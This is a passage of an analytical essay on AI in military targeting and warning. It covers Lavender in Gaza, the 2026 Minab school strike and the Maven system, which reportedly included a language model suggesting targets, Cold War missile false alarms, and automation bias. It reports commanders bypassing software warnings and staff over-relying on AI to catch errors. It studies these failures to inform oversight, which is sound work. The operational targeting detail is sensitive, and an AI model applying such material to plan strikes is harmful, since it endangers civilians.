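Scholars have mostly added legal analysis, which depends on the same reporting. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law, but that conclusion would lose much of its support if analysts examined every name independently, as the IDF maintains. Some papers also present the numbers as more certain than they are. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives Lavender "a 10% identification error margin", as though the reported result of one sample were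 a fixed property of the software. The film includes talk of an acceptable error rate of 15%, which would mean 5,550 wrong names out of 37,000. That figure is how much error someone was willing to accept, and it doesn't show that accuracy had fallen.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined apparent operational data that the Israeli military had posted online, and found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. That argument is hard to reconcile with the IDF's account of a procedure that worked, though it does not prove that the reviews lasted 20 seconds.

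Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) describes the Israeli military's own classified database, which by May 2025 named 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead. Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of the Guardian compared this with the total death toll and concluded that five in six of the dead were civilians. The military may also have killed fighters it could not name, but even if it killed twice as many fighters as it named, civilians would still be two-thirds of the dead.

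This does not mean that Lavender was wrong five times out of six, because a correctly identified militant may die with five relatives, and the total includes deaths unrelated to Lavender. Abraham told Screen Daily that the army killed most civilians knowingly, so the mistakes were not the main issue. If he is right, even a perfect list would have prevented only some of the deaths, and the decision to attack people at home mattered more than the error rate.

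Ben Daniel's claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is harder to establish. In the exchange with Halevi, Netanyahu reportedly then said that he didn't care about targets and wanted the army to bring down buildings, which an air force can do without a scoring system. AI may have mattered more for supplying enough targets, since officers had to record one for each attack.

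The IDF says it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents, according to Ben Kimon. Even 900 reviews would equal 6% of the 15,000 targets it attacked in the first 35 days of the war, which went on for much longer.

The share of Lavender's names that analysts rejected would help settle the dispute over the system, but the IDF has not published it. If the list was 90% accurate and analysts examined each name independently, they should have rejected up to 3,700 of the 37,000. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest that they were approving whatever the system produced. The IDF could publish this rate, along with the typical time between opening a file and approving it, without naming its sources.

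## Minab 2026: the strike on a school and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The school was on a list that people had compiled over many years, apparently as a naval building, whereas the list at issue in Gaza was produced by software. An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building looked like a school, but the correction never reached the database that planners used to develop targets. People soon asked whether AI was responsible, because the US military was using it to choose targets on a larger scale than ever before.

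### What Maven does and how fast the campaign moved

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of Project Maven. The first is a set of image models, trained on large amounts of drone footage and other imagery, that detect people and vehicles. The second is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen so that staff can follow a target or study the normal pattern of life around it. Google was the first big technology partner, but it left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it.

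By 2026 the system also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. It suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, but the pace was much higher at first. The Decoder cites a count of over 3,000 in the opening days.

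Israel's figure for Gaza, 15,000 targets in 35 days, is higher still. But Airwars found that the attacks on Iran covered more sites in their opening days than any recent American or Israeli campaign, including Gaza, did at its start. Both can be true because the opening days in Iran were unusually intense and one site can contain several targets.

If a proper review takes half an hour, 340 targets a day require 170 hours of work, or about 22 people working eight-hour days. That is a small staff for a command running a war, so the average pace did not rule out careful review. The first day was harder, but planners had weeks to prepare for it and could have checked fixed sites such as the school in advance.

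### The case for Maven and the evidence from Somalia

The Pentagon's case for these systems is mostly about speed. A Washington Post article carried in March by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) relays the claim that advanced AI can finish in seconds some work that once took hours or days. Supporters also argue that Maven makes targeting more accurate and so reduces civilian harm. This is possible, because people have more time to judge if software does the searching and copying, and seeing several sources on one screen can help them notice a contradiction they would miss in separate files.

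Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Image models have improved a great deal since then, and even a mediocre detector can be useful if it searches far more images than people could and someone checks what it finds. These figures have little to do with Minab, because no detector was needed to find the building there.

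Somalia offers a longer record, because Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. One or two bad strikes can kill 19 people, so they alone could account for the change in the rate.

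The comparison can't show that Maven caused either change. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and later that year he replaced the Obama administration's limits on strikes outside recognised war zones. Both decisions would probably have led to more strikes, and perhaps more deaths per strike, even without new software. The "before" period also includes the first months under the looser rules, which makes it a poor baseline. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not, but the military keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms assisted.

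The Intercept published the same investigation under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which suggests that AI caused the rise. Shabibi's more careful claim, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, holds up well. If the software had made strikes much safer, the rate of civilian deaths should probably have fallen, unless the new rules outweighed the improvement.

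A correct detection can still lead to a wrong attack. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Barakat, a survivor, the vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone decided too quickly what its presence meant.

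### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press found that the building had once been part of the base, but that Iran had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the strike (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The schoolyard had colourful murals. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families.

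28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. One father drove away with his son at about 10:35. At about 10:45, explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

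The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars, which spent months matching names to people and identified 157 victims, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults. It estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people and injured 95 to 111. A United Nations mission also counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

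Other figures are higher. In July, 25 U.S. senators (2026) cited reports that the strike had killed about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The number 168 comes from Iranian state media. The Associated Press reports it as the total toll, but Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives 168 children and another 14 adults. One of the two has probably mislabelled the figure. Airwars named only 123 children after months of work, so 168 is more likely to be the total.

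The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military finding held the United States responsible for hitting the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile. The finding suggested outdated targeting data as the reason. Months later, however, Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

### What the analyst saw in 2019

The analyst who noticed the change recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the authoritative target database. Bloomberg reported this in June, and The Decoder summarises the account. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. In a July 2026 letter, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a target and asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such doubts. That is the right question, because the analyst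 had done the difficult part and may have believed the note was enough.

The database is the Modernized Integrated Database, which also supplies the no-strike list. According to The Decoder, it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) traces the Minab error to an outdated target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency. If so, even repeated searches of the database for schools would have missed this one.

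One source told the Washington Post in March that the building was on the target list as a factory, but later reports say it was listed as a naval facility. The difference matters for the legal review because a naval building is usually a military objective by its nature, while a factory is one only if it helps the enemy's forces.

Old imagery only partly explains the strike. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery behind it was seven years old, but a picture taken in 2019 would still have been more recent than the building's conversion. Bloomberg found in September that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to a Chinese summary of its report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The picture behind the strike was therefore probably recent enough to show a school, at least if its quality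 matched that of the commercial images. The planners may have looked at it only to confirm the building's position, or relied on the label. A newer picture would have helped only if somebody had used it to check what the building was for.

### Which check should have caught the error

The written American procedure gave the military several chances to find the mistake. The table compares the published accounts with that procedure. The military has not released its own findings, and its current restricted rules may differ from the 2015 to 2018 versions.

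| Check | What it should have found | What apparently happened |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | A school in the description of the building's function | Developers did not know, and relied on the old record |
| Repeated reviews | The change of use | Reviews took place, but the record stayed the same |
| No-strike list | An entry for the school | Apparently none, because the database held a military site |
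| Vetting by intelligence agencies | The 2019 note, in another agency's reporting | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Age limit on intelligence | A target that needed new vetting | Warnings appeared and commanders bypassed them |
| Validation | An unlawful target | Could not help while the record described a military site |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Children in the building | Would have counted neighbours, not people thought to be military |
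| Last review before the attack | Anything the earlier checks had missed | Normally due 24 to 48 hours before, result unknown |

At least four of these checks relied on the database: target development, the no-strike comparison, validation and the estimate. Staff could have carried out all four as intended and still have approved the attack. This is a serious case of the shared-source error, because each office could honestly report that the target had passed.

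Vetting had the best chance of catching the error, because the 2019 note was in an intelligence tool that at least one of the agencies used. The Decoder reports that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether Centcom started vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

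Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that everyone there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of such changes. TribLIVE reports that a Centcom spokesman denied that the command had only one person assigned to this work, but gave no other number.

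The cuts may explain why nobody corrected the error, but they did not cause it, because it was at least six years old when they began. The office might not have corrected it even without the cuts, since it had existed for more than two years without doing so, and Iran may not have been its priority. Still, a list known to contain errors needs people to correct it, and the military removed some of those people less than a year before it fought a war in which it struck thousands of sites.

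### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In the most damaging report, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Reed (2026) recounts in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The officers had the targets added to the strike list anyway, shortly before the war. The alerts were part of the software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", to supply enough targets for the start of the war.

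Under the 2016 rules, targets with expired intelligence should have stayed off the list until staff had vetted and validated them again. If CNN's sources are right, commanders treated this requirement as advisory.

A practical explanation, though a weak excuse, is that a warning on nearly every target does not help anyone find the school. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 targets were out of date. At 20 targets per vetting session, the agencies would have needed 45 sessions, each lasting up to ten working days, and a commander who wanted all 900 on the first day might well have given up hope of finishing. But the targets did not all need the same scrutiny. Staff could have exempted obvious missile sites and sent the agencies the buildings whose use might have changed, especially those near homes and outside a base's inner fence. If that left 200 targets, ten sessions would have been enough, and the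 command had weeks to hold them.

The time pressure in Minab therefore came from the command's own plan. In Kabul, the strike cell believed a bomber might reach the airport within minutes. The Minab building had been on the target list for years, and the command would have lost very little by leaving it out of the first day's attacks, even if it had been a naval office.

### Whether AI was to blame

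Early reports blamed people rather than AI. The target was deliberate and probably came from a list that Centcom had built over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. At the time, the military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets. Crootof (2026), a legal scholar, also holds the Pentagon responsible and groups Minab with Kunduz and Kabul, two earlier U.S. mistakes that did not involve a language model.

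Bloomberg's later reports described a larger role for AI. In September, it reported that investigators had identified excessive reliance on AI as one cause, along with poor intelligence and old images. Some Centcom staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

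These reports are compatible because "AI was to blame" can mean several things. The evidence is strongly against one of them, that AI created the mistake by classifying the school as a military building. The false record was older than the system's use in Iran, and people had maintained it.

If Maven used the old database entry to rank the site, it repeated the entry's error. Its recommendation may still have done harm, because an officer who saw both the entry and the recommendation could have taken them for two separate pieces of evidence. The recommendation should not have made anyone more confident, since it was based on the same entry.

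Another claim, plausible but hard to test, is that AI hastened the attack. A system that proposes 1,000 targets in a day makes it easier to plan a first day with 1,000 strikes, which leaves less time for each. But commanders wanted a long list, and air forces have attacked long lists before without such software. The compound contained a Guard base, so a shorter list might well have included it.

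The best-supported claim is that staff relied on AI to catch the error and it failed to do so, which would be a form of automation bias. Staff believed the software would find outdated records, but the company says it was never meant to do this, and as a result nobody checked for them. A short written statement of what Maven does and does not check might have prevented the misunderstanding. A test before the war, using a few deliberately planted outdated records to see whether staff or software reported them, might also have prevented it.

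It isn't clear how this fits with the warnings CNN described. Perhaps the alerts gave a record's age without comparing the record with other sources, so users could tell that it was old but not that it was wrong. Or perhaps senior officers bypassed alerts that the staff below them believed had been resolved. The system's logs should show which happened.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but in Minab a human approval based on the old record would have been about as useful as no approval at all. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment, and that the search for an isolated machine error misses this. That fits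 the published evidence better than the view that AI caused the strike or the view that it played no part, though how much it amplified existing failures remains a guess.

### The unpublished investigation

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three phases. The first two answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. Cohen reports that staff completed both for the Minab strike within a week. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant images and reports. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

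Officials disagree about the reason. One told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third phase, and that an independent body had to do the work because so many agencies might share the blame. This argument is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency manages the database that was wrong. Other sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time and that leaders were trying to limit the damage. A year earlier, the agency's third-phase assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success, and its director later lost his job.

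The general delivered his findings to Centcom in April. In May, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end". According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the delay. In early December, there was still no sign of a published report. Less than a month after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and explained what it had done.

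Some delay is defensible, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to the official who spoke to CNN. But Centcom also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews while the strikes continued. The commanders choosing the next targets could have used that information, and Centcom could have shared it with them without publishing anything.

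The secrecy limits how far this account of the strike can be trusted. Nearly all of it comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency by blaming another. The 2019 note is the best-supported part, since several news organisations report it. The claims about expediency and reliance on AI come from fewer people, and they concern motives and expectations, which are easier to misremember than a database entry.

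### Using AI to find wrong records

Software could have helped save the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the military's records with public services such as Google Maps, and people to review any mismatch. Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

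This is a promising use, because a public map or a commercial satellite image does not depend on the military's database. An invented example suggests the cost. Suppose that a command has 10,000 records of buildings and 100 are wrong. A program flags 90% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones:

- wrong records flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- correct records flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- total to review: 585

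Only about 15% of the flags would be real errors. But at half an hour per flag, ten reviewers could check all 585 in under four working days and find 90 mistakes before a war began. Reviewing all 10,000 records would take them more than 12 five-day weeks.

The program would still miss ten wrong records. Those ten could become more dangerous than before if staff took the absence of a flag as proof that a record was right. Investigators reportedly found the same misplaced trust in Minab. Staff would still need to vet unflagged targets as usual.

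The program should also check public lists of schools and hospitals for any missing from the no-strike list. If it checks only proposed targets, it will not find an unlisted clinic next door to one. Checking the public lists would protect such buildings whether or not anyone had nominated them.

Such a program could be wrong if a map is out of date, or if an enemy who knows about the comparison labels a barracks as a school. A flag should therefore lead to a review, not directly to permanent protected status. It is even more important that the program never remove a place from the no-strike list because a map no longer shows a school there. A mistaken removal could kill the pupils, while a mistaken flag wastes half an hour.

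A model can also lose its independence without anyone noticing. If its developers train it on the military's own labels, it may learn to classify a walled compound with an old naval code as a naval compound. If the program shows reviewers the existing label first, they may mistake a football pitch for a parade ground. Asking them to describe the building before they see the label would avoid this and take no longer.

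None of this helps unless a flag has consequences. According to CNN, Centcom already had software that correctly warned of old intelligence. A rule that suspends a flagged target until a named person has looked at new evidence would have kept the school off the first day's list. A commander might still need an exception for an urgent threat, but someone would have to record the reason, and "expediency" would be hard to justify in writing.

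## Missile warning: checking an alarm within minutes

American intelligence agencies normally have ten working days to vet a target. Officers judging whether a nuclear attack had begun had far less time, because a missile fired from Soviet territory would land in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. In 1979 and 1980, their computers repeatedly showed attacks that were not happening, and each time the officers recognized the error within minutes. They could do this largely because engineers had decided years earlier which sensors to build and who would see the data.

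### Two kinds of sensor

American satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms, describes this use of two different physical effects as a fundamental feature of the design. Many natural events look like a launch to an infrared sensor but give a radar nothing to track. A piece of old rocket falling out of orbit can look like a missile to a radar, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. The radar is therefore an independent check on the satellite, and errors that affect both should be rare.

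On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in the Defense Secretary and the national security adviser, but no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted moment of impact passed. The radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), by William Odom, a White House military assistant, describes how he listened to the call and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He heard repeatedly that NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, had high confidence in the system, which meant only that the equipment seemed to be working.

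### The ladder of conferences

When a sensor or computer reported a possible attack, officers at four command posts conferred by telephone. The posts were NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference and count how often officers used them.

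| Conference | Who takes part | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | None, then or earlier |

Duty officers examined a possible threat about every four days and seldom had to call in senior people. NORAD's commander ended each display conference by judging whether the data indicated a threat. If they did, senior people joined the next conference, which began measures to help forces survive an attack.

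As in targeting, escalating an alarm brings in more authority but not necessarily more evidence. Odom noted in October that he could have put the President on the line instantly, but the President would have had "only the uncertain data". Escalating in steps helps mainly because each step takes a little time, during which another sensor can confirm the launch or fail to.

Two sensors cannot settle every case. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands during troop training. The possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers had to determine where it would land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew the missiles would come down in Kamchatka.

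### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system, which automatically passed the warning to command centres in three countries. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded for delivery (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Most of the times in this section come from that memorandum.

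| Time after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| At once | NORAD begins its alert procedures, and the Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon notice signs that do not fit a real attack |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's staff begin to notice them too |
| Under 6 minutes | The conference concludes that the attack is not real |

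The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers outside NORAD received some sensor data directly and could compare it with the attack on NORAD's display, which exposed the error. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way, perhaps because it counts to a later, more formal step.

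By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the President on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Carter wrote on the memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software for testing the computers had passed into the live display, and that nobody could explain how. It corrects the newspaper story, still repeated in many accounts, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty only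 had to establish that no missiles were flying, which is much easier than finding out why a computer shows them.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The first failure, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes the one on 3 June, which lasted about half an hour. The clock times below combine the intervals in that document with the starting time in the senators' report.

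| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:26 a.m. | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards 200 |
| By 2:28 | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:32 | The same display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:38 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 missiles that have supposedly landed already |
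| 2:58 | A threat assessment conference, called in the meantime, ends |
| 2:59 | The bomber alert ends |

The Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of an attack from the sensors. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts. Within a few minutes everyone concluded that the data were wrong.

Comparing the warning with the sensors mattered most, because the fault was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results. A single chip there could corrupt the results, so even two perfect sensors would not have helped an officer who saw only the final message. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

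The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A program installed to catch the error missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD declared almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

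In the best-known story from these years, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the President when another call cancelled the alarm. Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, tells the story second-hand in his memoirs. The National Security Archive places it on 9 November, but the hour fits 3 June much better. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski also held off calling the President while he waited for confirmation.

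### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, treats that claim with caution. By his own account, Petrov based his judgment on three things: he thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and did not fully trust a new system. Other sources indicate that there was an alarm and a high-level inquiry, which reportedly found that software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult light.

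Petrov's crew looked at the satellites' visual images and could not confirm a launch. This check was only partly independent, because the images came from the same system as the alarm. It worked because the fault was in how the software read the signal, and a person could look at the images without relying on the software. Soviet radars could not have been used to check the alarm until much later, because they were too far from the United States to detect missiles early.

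Podvig thinks higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. It had apparently gone up the whole chain automatically, as earlier alarms had. Even if leaders had believed it, their normal next step was to issue a preliminary command that enabled the forces to receive a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. Podvig's argument about the procedure is strong, but his view of what the higher commanders would have concluded is less certain because, as he acknowledges, almost no documents are available.

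### Why a few minutes were enough

These officers reached the right answer in about six minutes, while the Kabul strike cell had eight hours and got it wrong. One reason is that the officers had a much narrower question to answer. A large missile attack has to produce heat, radar tracks and, before long, explosions, so an officer can check for signs that must be there if the alarm is true. The strike cell had no comparable sign to distinguish a bomber's errands from an aid worker's.

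Satellites and radars also collected evidence continuously, so nobody had to send a drone or find out who occupied an office. People knew their jobs in advance too. Under the 1985 procedure described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's duty director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened the first conference. In Kunduz, by contrast, hospital staff had to find an official who could reach someone able to stop the attack.

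Finally, the first response could be undone, unlike firing a missile at a car. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the Defense Secretary explains that bombers had once stayed in the air with nuclear weapons on board. By 1980 they waited on the ground, so crews had to get ready at any sign of an attack, however doubtful. Starting the engines early left more time to check the alarm, and the crews could switch them off again.

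But even a reversible action may alarm the other side. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and begin one of their own, and an unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom dismissed the complaint as propaganda, but the danger would have been real even if Brezhnev was insincere.

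### How much was luck

Brown told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. Four computer errors in seven months had done no lasting harm, but that is weak evidence for his claim. If each error had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been an 81% chance that all four ended safely (0.95⁴).

According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the result could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time, or if relations had been more tense. Hart and Goldwater's figures show 147 possible threats in 547 days, so the chance that one would begin in any given half hour was roughly 0.6%. A false alarm was therefore unlikely to coincide with a missile test on an ordinary night. In a crisis, both sides might move forces and launch more missiles,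 so a false display could more easily seem to match something real.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also credits low tension for some of the scepticism in November 1979. Low tension explains less about the later alarms, because Soviet troops were in Afghanistan by June 1980 and the autumn of 1983 was one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. Even so, Petrov doubted that an attack would come without a crisis leading up to it. That was a sensible use of background knowledge, but if the same error had occurred during a war in Europe, background knowledge would have made the alarm more believable.

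Officers could also mistake a real attack for a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Frequent false alarms make a true one easier to dismiss. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried about "complacency" in handling false alarms.

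### What changed afterwards

After the November alarm, the Air Force set up a separate $16 million test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. After June, NORAD replaced the imitation warnings with ordinary test messages and gave its staff a display that showed what they were sending out. Its commander now had to release every outgoing warning, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

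The Strategic Air Command also changed its first response. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) describes a new rule under which bombers would wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for data directly from the sensors. This check added some delay, which could matter if a submarine had fired from close by.

The senators recommended that one command judge whether an attack was under way and another manage the response, much as targeting separates vetting from validation.

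These changes addressed known faults but could not prevent new ones. In 1985, GAO auditors told Congress that false events were still occurring.

### AI and the promise of human control

Governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. An American defence law passed the following month makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

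A promise that a human will make the final decision gives little protection against a false warning, because a president could still order a launch after software wrongly reports an attack. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the President as well as in carrying out orders. How much this involvement protects against a false warning depends on what the humans can see. The officers of 1979 and 1980 caught the errors by comparing a processed display with data from the sensors. They could not have done so if a program had merged everything into one estimate of the threat.

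AI could still be useful in warning. A good image model might tell sunlight from a rocket flame more reliably than the Soviet software of 1983 did, and fewer false alarms would make officers more likely to believe a real one. But the model would be hard to test on a mass attack because there has never been one. Developers would have to rely on simulations, and a model trained on them might report an attack with especially high confidence if a simulation reached the live system by mistake, as happened in November 1979. It would be safer to use the model alongside the direct sensor displays than in place of them.

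A false warning also matters more if a country would fire before any missile lands. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia added massive launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that Russia prefers to fire on warning alone, because the reasons that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions still apply.

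## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

People who promise to keep a human in charge assume that the human will notice when the machine is wrong. NORAD's officers noticed the machine's error within minutes, but some of the staff who planned the Minab strike reportedly expected software to catch errors for them. We can't tell from cases like these how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows how many errors they saw in total. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by deciding when the machine is wrong and counting how often people follow it.

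### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

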